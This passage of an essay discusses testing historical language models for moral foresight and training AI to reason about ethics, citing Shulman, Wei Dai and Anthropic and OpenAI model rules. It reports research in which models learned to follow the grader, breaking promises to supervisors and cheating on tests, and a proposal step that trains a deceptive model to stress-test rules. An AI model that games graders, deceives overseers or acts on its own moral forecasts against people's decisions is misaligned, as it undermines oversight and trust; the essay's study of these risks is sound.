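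None of these tests concerns morality, and forecasting moral opinion is different from making good moral judgments. Bentham supported votes for women but expected nobody to accept the idea, so a test of his forecasts alone would have missed his support.

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a moral test. The researchers turned 12 moral questions from old and current opinion polls into sentences for Talkie to complete with a verdict and a reason. Talkie's completion for striking a misbehaving child was "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse." Its verdict on the death penalty for murder was also that it is justifiable. Its completion for marriage between people of different races was that it is unsuccessful, because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage."

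These answers are conventional for the time, but Yakura and colleagues were studying how talking to Talkie affects people today, not looking for unconventional answers. Before the experiment, their participants tended to believe that people valued kindness and honesty more a century ago than now. Among the 121 who used Talkie, the average rating of people a century ago fell from 5.5 to 4.7 out of 7. To study this effect, the researchers kept one answer to each question, usually favoring the position Talkie took most often. A search for dissent would also need to look at the rarer answers.

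Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a historical language model reaches moral views ahead of its period. Existing models mainly show that this kind of training reproduces the period's opinions. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), for instance, describes a classical Chinese model that repeats its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank. This is expected of a system that learns to predict text, and it doesn't show what the same model would conclude if it reasoned carefully about who is harmed.

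### What a moral test would need

A moral test would need a cut-off date before opinion changed. There may not be enough text to train a model with a cut-off of 1785 and see whether it could match Bentham. Most of the text Luo and colleagues gathered comes from the 19th century, and Breen found that Talkie could not write convincingly in much older English. A cut-off of 1930 is more practical and still leaves plenty of later moral change to test. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents a set of Polish models, also lists the Ranke-4B family, with cut-offs from 1913 to 1946. If one of the earlier Ranke-4B models rejected a common view, researchers could check whether that view was already losing support in the text available to the later ones.

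The test would then need questions on which opinion changed after the cut-off. Interracial marriage is a clear case in the United States, where Gallup found 4 per cent approval in 1958 and 94 per cent in 2021. But the list should not consist only of questions about whether to leave people alone. English law did not treat a husband's rape of his wife as a crime until 1991, so a model trained on texts up to 1930 would have to identify a victim whom the law ignored. Compulsory sterilisation is especially useful, because a model that merely extended the fashionable opinions of 1930 would get it wrong.

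The test would also need questions on which the common view has survived. In the 1930s, for example, most Americans supported the death penalty for murder, and a smaller majority still does. Without them, a model could get a perfect score by contradicting every common view of 1930.

Suppose a model is tested on 20 questions where the common view later changed and 20 where it did not, and it rejects the common view on 8 of the first group and 2 of the second. Eight of its ten rejections matched a later change, a hit rate of 80 per cent. If the second group had contained 80 questions instead of 20, the model would have rejected the common view on 8 of them at the same rate, and its hit rate would have been only 50 per cent, even though the model was no worse. Researchers should therefore report separately how often a model rejects views that later changed (40 per cent here) and views that did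 not (10 per cent).

Yakura and colleagues chose questions that a reader before 1930 would understand and removed explicitly moral words from the part they supplied, so that the wording would not suggest a verdict. Researchers should also search the training text for each conclusion, because the model may have copied it from a pamphlet instead of reasoning its way to it. If they train the model to reason before testing it, they must make sure the training examples do not reveal the answers to related questions.

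talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page offers a useful control, a model with the same design and amount of computation as Talkie that learned from the modern web instead. If this twin gave the same answer as Talkie to a question on which opinion has changed completely, the likeliest explanation would be that the question was badly worded or that neither model had understood it.

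## Training an AI to reason as the dissenters did

Someone who adopts Bentham's harm test today has to trust that it will work on questions where nobody yet knows which answers later generations will accept. A developer training an AI system to reason well about ethics faces the same problem when deciding which answers to reward.

Training works best when answers are easy to check. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader (usually another program) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, so a developer can score millions of attempts without asking a mathematician, but no program can check whether it is wrong to eat meat.

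A developer could test a model on past moral questions, using present opinion as the answer key, but this wouldn't escape the calibration problem because it assumes that later opinion was right. Most people in 1700 accepted slavery and almost nobody does now, so the developer could pose the question as it stood in 1700 and see whether the model reached today's answer. A way of reasoning that did well on many such questions might deserve trust on open ones. But even a developer who is sure that slavery was wrong will find the answer key hard to use.

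### Three training designs

The simplest design is to train a model to continue Bentham's essays, the Germantown protest, Woolman's journal and similar texts. The model may learn good habits from the worked examples in these texts, such as listing everyone a practice could hurt, but the texts also contain the dissenters' mistakes. A model that imitated Bentham well would defend his workhouses for poor children and repeat his claim that masturbation ruins people's health. The developer could leave such passages out, but then the developer's own moral opinions would determine what the model learned.

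A developer could instead reward a model for reaching verdicts that later generations accepted. The model would read a description of a question as it stood at some date, reason about it and give a verdict. Because the reward would depend only on the verdict, the model could earn it through any reasoning, including a shortcut. The surveys described earlier suggest that opinions people can defend by appealing to harm or fairness tend to gain ground, especially on sex and marriage. A model that learned this pattern could score well without making any moral judgement of its own. ProgressGym's prediction task has the same weakness.

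Under the third design, the developer tests different rules of reasoning on questions with checkable answers, keeps the rules that do best, and then applies them to ethics. The developer does not reward any moral conclusions.

### Shulman's proposal

Carl Shulman, who researches the effects of advanced AI, described this last design in an interview with 80,000 Hours. It builds on constitutional AI, a method in which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, writes rules in ordinary language and a model judges which of two answers follows them better. Shulman would use rules for good reasoning, such as stating a hypothesis before looking at the data and asking whether the verdict would be the same if the interested parties had swapped sides.

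The proposal has four steps:

1. Write several sets of rules, each as small and simple as possible.
2. Have models follow each set, and measure how often they get checkable questions right.
3. Train a model to deceive people while appearing to obey the rules, and keep improving the rules until it fails.
4. Apply the best rules to questions that nobody can check.

Shulman wants the sets to be small because an enormous rulebook could contain the answer to every test question. Moral theories with a special clause for each accepted opinion raise the same worry.

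Shulman's best evidence that a general rule can make a large difference comes from scientific publishing. When researchers repeat studies from prestigious journals, they get the original result only about half the time, largely because authors and editors favour striking findings. Some journals now accept a study based on its plan and promise to publish whatever it finds. Shulman reports that these studies replicate about as often as their statistics imply. The rule works for studies on any subject, which gives some hope that good rules of reasoning will also work in ethics.

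The philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, develops the idea in *Can AI do philosophy?* under the name "the Carl plan". He imagines several superintelligent systems, each with a different "epistemic constitution". One might give a lot of weight to intuitions and another very little. They might also differ in how much they value simplicity, or in whether they trust intuitions about particular cases more than those about general principles.

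That last difference matters for the dispute over Bentham. Karnofsky prefers to reason from a few principles, while many critics of utilitarianism would rather give up a principle than accept a terrible conclusion about a case. If systems that put principles ahead of judgments about cases did consistently better on checkable questions, that would give Karnofsky's approach some indirect support from outside ethics.

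The dissenters' errors suggest roughly which mistakes good rules of reasoning could correct. Las Casas believed what Portuguese traders told him about their captives, and the Pennsylvania Quakers believed that solitude would reform prisoners. Better habits with evidence might have prevented both errors. Shulman notes that opponents of reform also relied on false or absurd factual claims. Some argued for barring women from a profession because women did not want to enter it, but if that were true, there would have been no need to bar them. Shulman's rule about swapping the parties would have helped with self-interest, which the harm test does not correct for. Mill might have asked what he would think of an Indian company that ruled Britain as the East India Company ruled India.

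Such rules would not have settled the dispute over Bentham's plan for Panopticon schools, because a critic can agree with him about all the facts and still object.

Bentham's Bulldog grants that reasoning well may not be enough in ethics without the right intuitions to start from. He replies that training might supply those too, because human intuitions often go wrong through known biases, such as insensitivity to the size of a problem, and a superintelligent system presumably would not have those biases. That is plausible for biases that also cause errors on questions with checkable answers. A system that ignored numbers would forecast flood damage badly, and its developer would notice. But a system could give a caged hen's pain no weight and still predict everything she will do, so its forecasts would not show that this was a mistake.

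The gap is narrower for someone who thinks, as Karnofsky roughly does, that moral truths are facts about what people would value if they were better informed and more thoughtful. Bentham's Bulldog points out that such facts are easier to check. Researchers could have a system predict how people's opinions of meat would change after a week inside a poultry farm, or after a month of discussion, and then run the experiment. A realist would reply that this measures only what people come to think. A month of discussion also falls far short of full reflection.

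### Answers the model already knows

A modern model's judgment about slavery shows almost nothing about its reasoning, because its training data includes how the dispute ended. Shulman raises the same problem for long-range forecasting in general, since the training data often contains the answers. Ideally, he would test scientific forecasting by giving a system only what people knew in 1900 and seeing whether it could anticipate quantum mechanics.

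Historical language models such as Talkie-1930 come closest to making a moral version of that test possible, but they are much weaker than the best modern models. If one of them failed to identify what was wrong with a practice of its time, the cause might be the method it was following or its general inability to follow a long argument. The best modern models were trained on the answers, so developers who want a model that mostly was not have to accept weaker reasoning.

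Shulman's proposal partly avoids this choice, because developers can select the rules by testing them on events that happened after a model's training data ended. They could then save the history of moral change for a final test instead of using it up in training. That test would still require a model whose training data did not include the answers.

### Too few independent cases

A program learning the board game Go can play millions of separate games against itself. Economists who want to predict recessions have only one world economy to learn from, and what happens in one country affects the others. Shulman thinks large historical questions are like recessions in this respect. A developer can write many questions about the 20th century, but they will contain far fewer independent pieces of evidence than there are questions.

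Training a model on one of these questions also gives it hints about the answers to others. Shulman imagines a developer taking a system that knows only the science of 1900 and training it to answer questions about quantum mechanics correctly. If the developer then asks whether anyone will build nuclear weapons, the system has already had a large hint. Similarly, a model rewarded for condemning slavery and supporting votes for women has a strong hint that it should also condemn laws against interracial marriage.

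A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer has found ten moral changes. The developer trains a model on nine of them, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each change has served once as the test. Each time, the model has to say whether a practice that most people accepted was acceptable. If it guesses, it has an even chance of being right, and the probability of *k* right answers out of ten is

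Pr(*k*) = C(10, *k*) / 2¹⁰

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions from ten. The table compares guessing with a method that gets each question right 70 per cent of the time.

| Right answers | Guessing | A method that is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 5.5% | 38% |
| 9 or more | 1.1% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3% |

The model needs at least nine right answers out of ten to meet the usual statistical standard, under which guessing would do as well less than 5 per cent of the time. A method that was right 70 per cent of the time would be well worth having, but it would fail this test about 85 per cent of the time.

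These figures also assume that the ten changes are independent. Suppose instead that they fall into three groups of four, three and three, and that the model gets each group either entirely right or entirely wrong. A model that guesses then has a one in eight chance of getting all ten right, and otherwise gets at least three wrong. Its chance of scoring eight or more rises from 5.5 to 12.5 per cent, so even a perfect score no longer meets the standard.

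A high score is also weaker evidence if the developer tries many sets of rules and keeps the best. If twenty sets all amount to independent guessing, the chance that at least one scores nine or more is about 19 per cent. A developer who reported only the best set would be doing what admirers of Bentham do when they choose him after his causes have succeeded. The developer can avoid this by following one of Shulman's own rules and announcing before the test which set of rules will be used.

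Testing a model on a moral change that was left out of its training also doesn't remove the hints. In most of the familiar cases, reformers asked society to include a group or to stop punishing someone, and they won. A model could learn from nine such cases that the reformers always win, and apply this to the tenth without considering the arguments. It would get the same score as a model that had learned to ask who is harmed, which is what the developer hoped for.

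Adding failed causes to the test can help to identify a model that always sides with the reformers. If the developer adds ten, such a model gets only ten out of twenty. The additions could include Prohibition, compulsory sterilisation and the belief of the Shakers, an American religious group, that everyone should be celibate. Using twenty questions also makes the test more sensitive. A guesser has about a 2 per cent chance of getting 15 or more right, compared with about 42 per cent for a method that is right 70 per cent of the time.

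The failed causes should include some that promised to prevent suffering, such as Prohibition and compulsory sterilisation. A model that sided with whoever made such a promise would support both. To get these cases right, a model would have to check whether each cause's claims were true and what its remedy would do to people, as Bentham's test requires.

It would still be hard to find ten successes and ten failures that do not overlap. The experiments on how people's opinions change would provide many more cases, because thousands of people can change their minds fairly independently. Similarly, Shulman says a system could learn about love affairs from millions of separate lives. But a model that learned to predict how individuals' opinions change might mainly learn what persuades them.

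### Learning what the grader likes

Nearly all graders today, human or automated, treat slavery as wrong. A model could therefore earn the same rewards by working out why slavery is wrong or by predicting what graders think of it. The two approaches give different answers only where the graders are mistaken, and those are the cases where people would want an AI that reasons like the dissenters.

There is evidence that models can learn to aim for what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The paper studies versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a single training run, which used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

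To measure this, they made two copies of the same model and trained each on invented documents. The first copy read that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The second read the reverse. Each copy then got a coding task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the model keeps promises because its developers want honesty, the first copy should keep its promise more often than the second. If the model follows the grader, the first copy should break its promise more often.

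| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version often wrote in its reasoning that it was following the grader. On simpler questions of coding style, the models also tended to follow the grader over users and developers, and generally did so more as the run went on. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues studied a version of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, that had learned to cheat on tests. Learning to cheat raised its sensitivity to the grader from 33 to 86 points.

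The researchers used invented documents because telling a model what the grader wants can spoil the test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should do what users preferred because graders would reward that. Similarly, a model trained to dissent by graders who admire independent thinking might learn to produce the kinds of dissent they admire. At an AI company today, that might mean saying a lot about factory farming and very little that would embarrass people at the company.

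None of these experiments concerned ethics beyond keeping a promise, and the versions tested had not gone through the safety training that companies give models before release. But more safety training may not remove the problem. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants will earn high rewards, so training would not discourage it from making those predictions.

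Researchers could adapt the dissenters' method into a test of moral independence by training one copy of a model on documents implying that graders approve of a disputed practice, and another on documents implying that they disapprove. A model that judges the practice by whom it harms should reach much the same verdict in both cases. Lay and Woolman likewise condemned slaveholding when the Yearly Meeting tolerated it, and Woolman continued to condemn it after the meeting changed its position.

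### Doubts about training philosophical skill

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currency, has argued for years that people working on AI safety neglect the more basic question of whether AI systems will be any good at philosophy. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* he describes the positions of four people he knows in the field, which he finds far from reassuring. One expects to hand philosophical questions to digital copies of human minds. Another has an unpublished idea that should make the problem easy. A third keeps the problem in the back of their mind, and the fourth thinks it is important but works on something else.

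Wei Dai is also sceptical of Shulman's plan. People understand fairly well how science makes progress, but nobody has a comparable account of philosophy, and the two don't look much alike. He therefore thinks it would be surprising if the same training worked for both. Cryptographers, for example, have to be clever and extremely careful, yet in his experience most are not especially good at philosophy. Philosophy seems to require something else, perhaps good philosophical intuitions, and a developer cannot reward a quality that nobody knows how to describe.

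If he is right, AI systems may get much better at building things while getting only slightly better at judging what is worth building. In an interview for the research organisation Forethought, Wei Dai and the researcher Fin Moorhouse discussed whether this lag is inevitable.

A commenter on Wei Dai's post gave a different diagnosis, arguing that people reason badly in long abstract chains and that anyone who wants to do good philosophy should keep testing ideas against the world, for instance by building an institution. Wei Dai asked which philosophical questions that would clarify. The dissenters' history partly supports the commenter, since Fry learned about solitude by visiting prisoners, and Woolman learned about the taking of Native land by travelling to see where its owners had gone. But they mostly learned about other people's situations, and it is harder to think of an experience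 that would settle whether happiness is the only thing that matters.

Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful than Wei Dai. He thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He argues that evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, not for getting philosophy right, but that this made them intelligent, and some philosophical knowledge came as a by-product. General intelligence might bring the same by-product in machines, especially if developers aim for it. He admits that it might also produce only consistency, so that a system with bad starting points would end up with a coherent set of errors. Slavery's defenders in the American South had arrived at something similar.

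He also proposes an "escalating ladder", based on the observation that people can often recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Human philosophers would grade and train AI systems until the systems were somewhat better at philosophy than the humans. Those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. Different lines of systems could develop separately, and if they all reached the same answer, that would be a sign that it was true.

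Moorhouse, who interviewed him for another Forethought episode, doubted that systems could keep evaluating themselves as reliably as this requires. The two also discussed the danger that people could lock in something mediocre by selecting against moral conclusions that strike them as weird.

As a safeguard, graders are supposed to mark the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agree with the answer. But Bentham's Bulldog allows them to treat a wildly wrong answer as evidence that the reasoning went wrong, and any sensible grader would. In 1785, a fair-minded examiner could have read "Offences Against One's Self", found no specific flaw, and still marked it down because the conclusion seemed monstrous. The examiner would have been following a good rule, because most arguments for conclusions that seem monstrous are bad.

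Agreement between separate lines of AI systems would be weaker evidence that they were right if they had all learned from the same books and websites. They could then share the same errors, much as the countries that inherited English law shared its ban on sodomy.

### Arguing for a view and acting on it

If a model reached a bold moral conclusion, such as that a practice nearly everyone accepts is seriously wrong, its developers would have to decide what they wanted it to do next. The dissenters responded to their own conclusions in very different ways. Bentham wrote his down and put it away, while Benezet published pamphlets. Woolman refused to write wills that passed on slaves. Other opponents of slavery broke the law by hiding people who had escaped.

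In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be free to reach new and controversial conclusions when thinking about ethics, but to keep a very strong default of acting in conventional, expected ways. If Claude's reasoning leads to a conclusion that seriously conflicts with values most people share, such as opposition to murder, torture and lying, Claude should take this as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing it seems. Claude may object, and may decline to help with something it considers wrong, but it should not deceive people or sabotage their work. If Claude comes to understand ethics better than people do, Anthropic hopes it will persuade them by legitimate argument.

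This rule would treat the dissenters unequally. The Germantown protesters argued that slavery broke rules against theft and adultery that their readers already accepted, so their conclusion was consistent with widely shared values even though it condemned a common practice. Bentham's defence of sodomy contradicted a moral conviction that almost everyone in England held. An AI following the rule in 1785 would have had reason to distrust his argument, though it could still have set it out for others to judge. The rule would also have counted against Bentham's defence of infanticide, and against the argument for forced sterilisation, at least until educated opinion came to accept the latter.

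OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, focuses more on who gets to decide. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the October 2026 version, explains that models need good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, but must stay faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version adds a default that models follow relevant social norms.

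The most relevant passage of OpenAI's Model Spec, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contains a warning against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". A model may point out consequences that a user has overlooked and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would conclude as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI applies the same approach to instructions from developers and from itself. It also asks models to flag their disagreements and to support people who want to correct them or shut them down.

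That rules out the most tempting use of a model trained on vindicated conclusions. Such a model might forecast that people in 2100 will condemn some present practice, then work against it on their behalf. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), published before the October revision, already treated benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue on their own.

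In an ordinary case, a model that did as its user asked and stated its disagreement would behave much as Woolman did when he wrote the bill of sale. He later came to think that this had not been enough. Anthropic's rule leaves more room for his later refusal.

More broadly, Mowshowitz sees OpenAI as mostly giving its models rules for action, while Anthropic puts more weight on character and virtue. The October revision also cut back guidance about kindness and loving humanity. OpenAI described this as a matter of style, but Mowshowitz thinks it was a mistake. The history gives some reason to agree with him. If Woolman succeeded largely because of his sympathy for other people, a model that had learned only rules would lack the main cause of his success.

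The case for letting a model argue but not act depends partly on how often its bold claims are right. If later generations would accept 40 per cent of them, that would be an impressive record, but a model that acted on all of them would still be wrong more often than right. If it only argues, other people can look for the mistake before anyone gets hurt. Scale also matters, because millions of copies of a model may make the same error on the same day, whereas Woolman was one man and would have done little damage if he had been wrong.

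People who hid escaped slaves did more good than they would have by writing another pamphlet, and a model bound by these rules would not have joined them. But the eugenicists who arranged sterilisations also acted on a moral view they thought the future would share. A developer who wants to permit the first kind of action and forbid the second needs a way to tell them apart in advance, and none of the three training designs yet provides one.

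Arguing can also do harm. If a model presses its moral views on hundreds of millions of users, it may help create the agreement that later seems to vindicate it, as the Quakers' pamphlets did on a much smaller scale. Bentham avoided this by leaving his essay on sodomy unpublished. A developer could avoid it by recording some of a model's bold claims, with their dates and arguments, and keeping them sealed for several decades.
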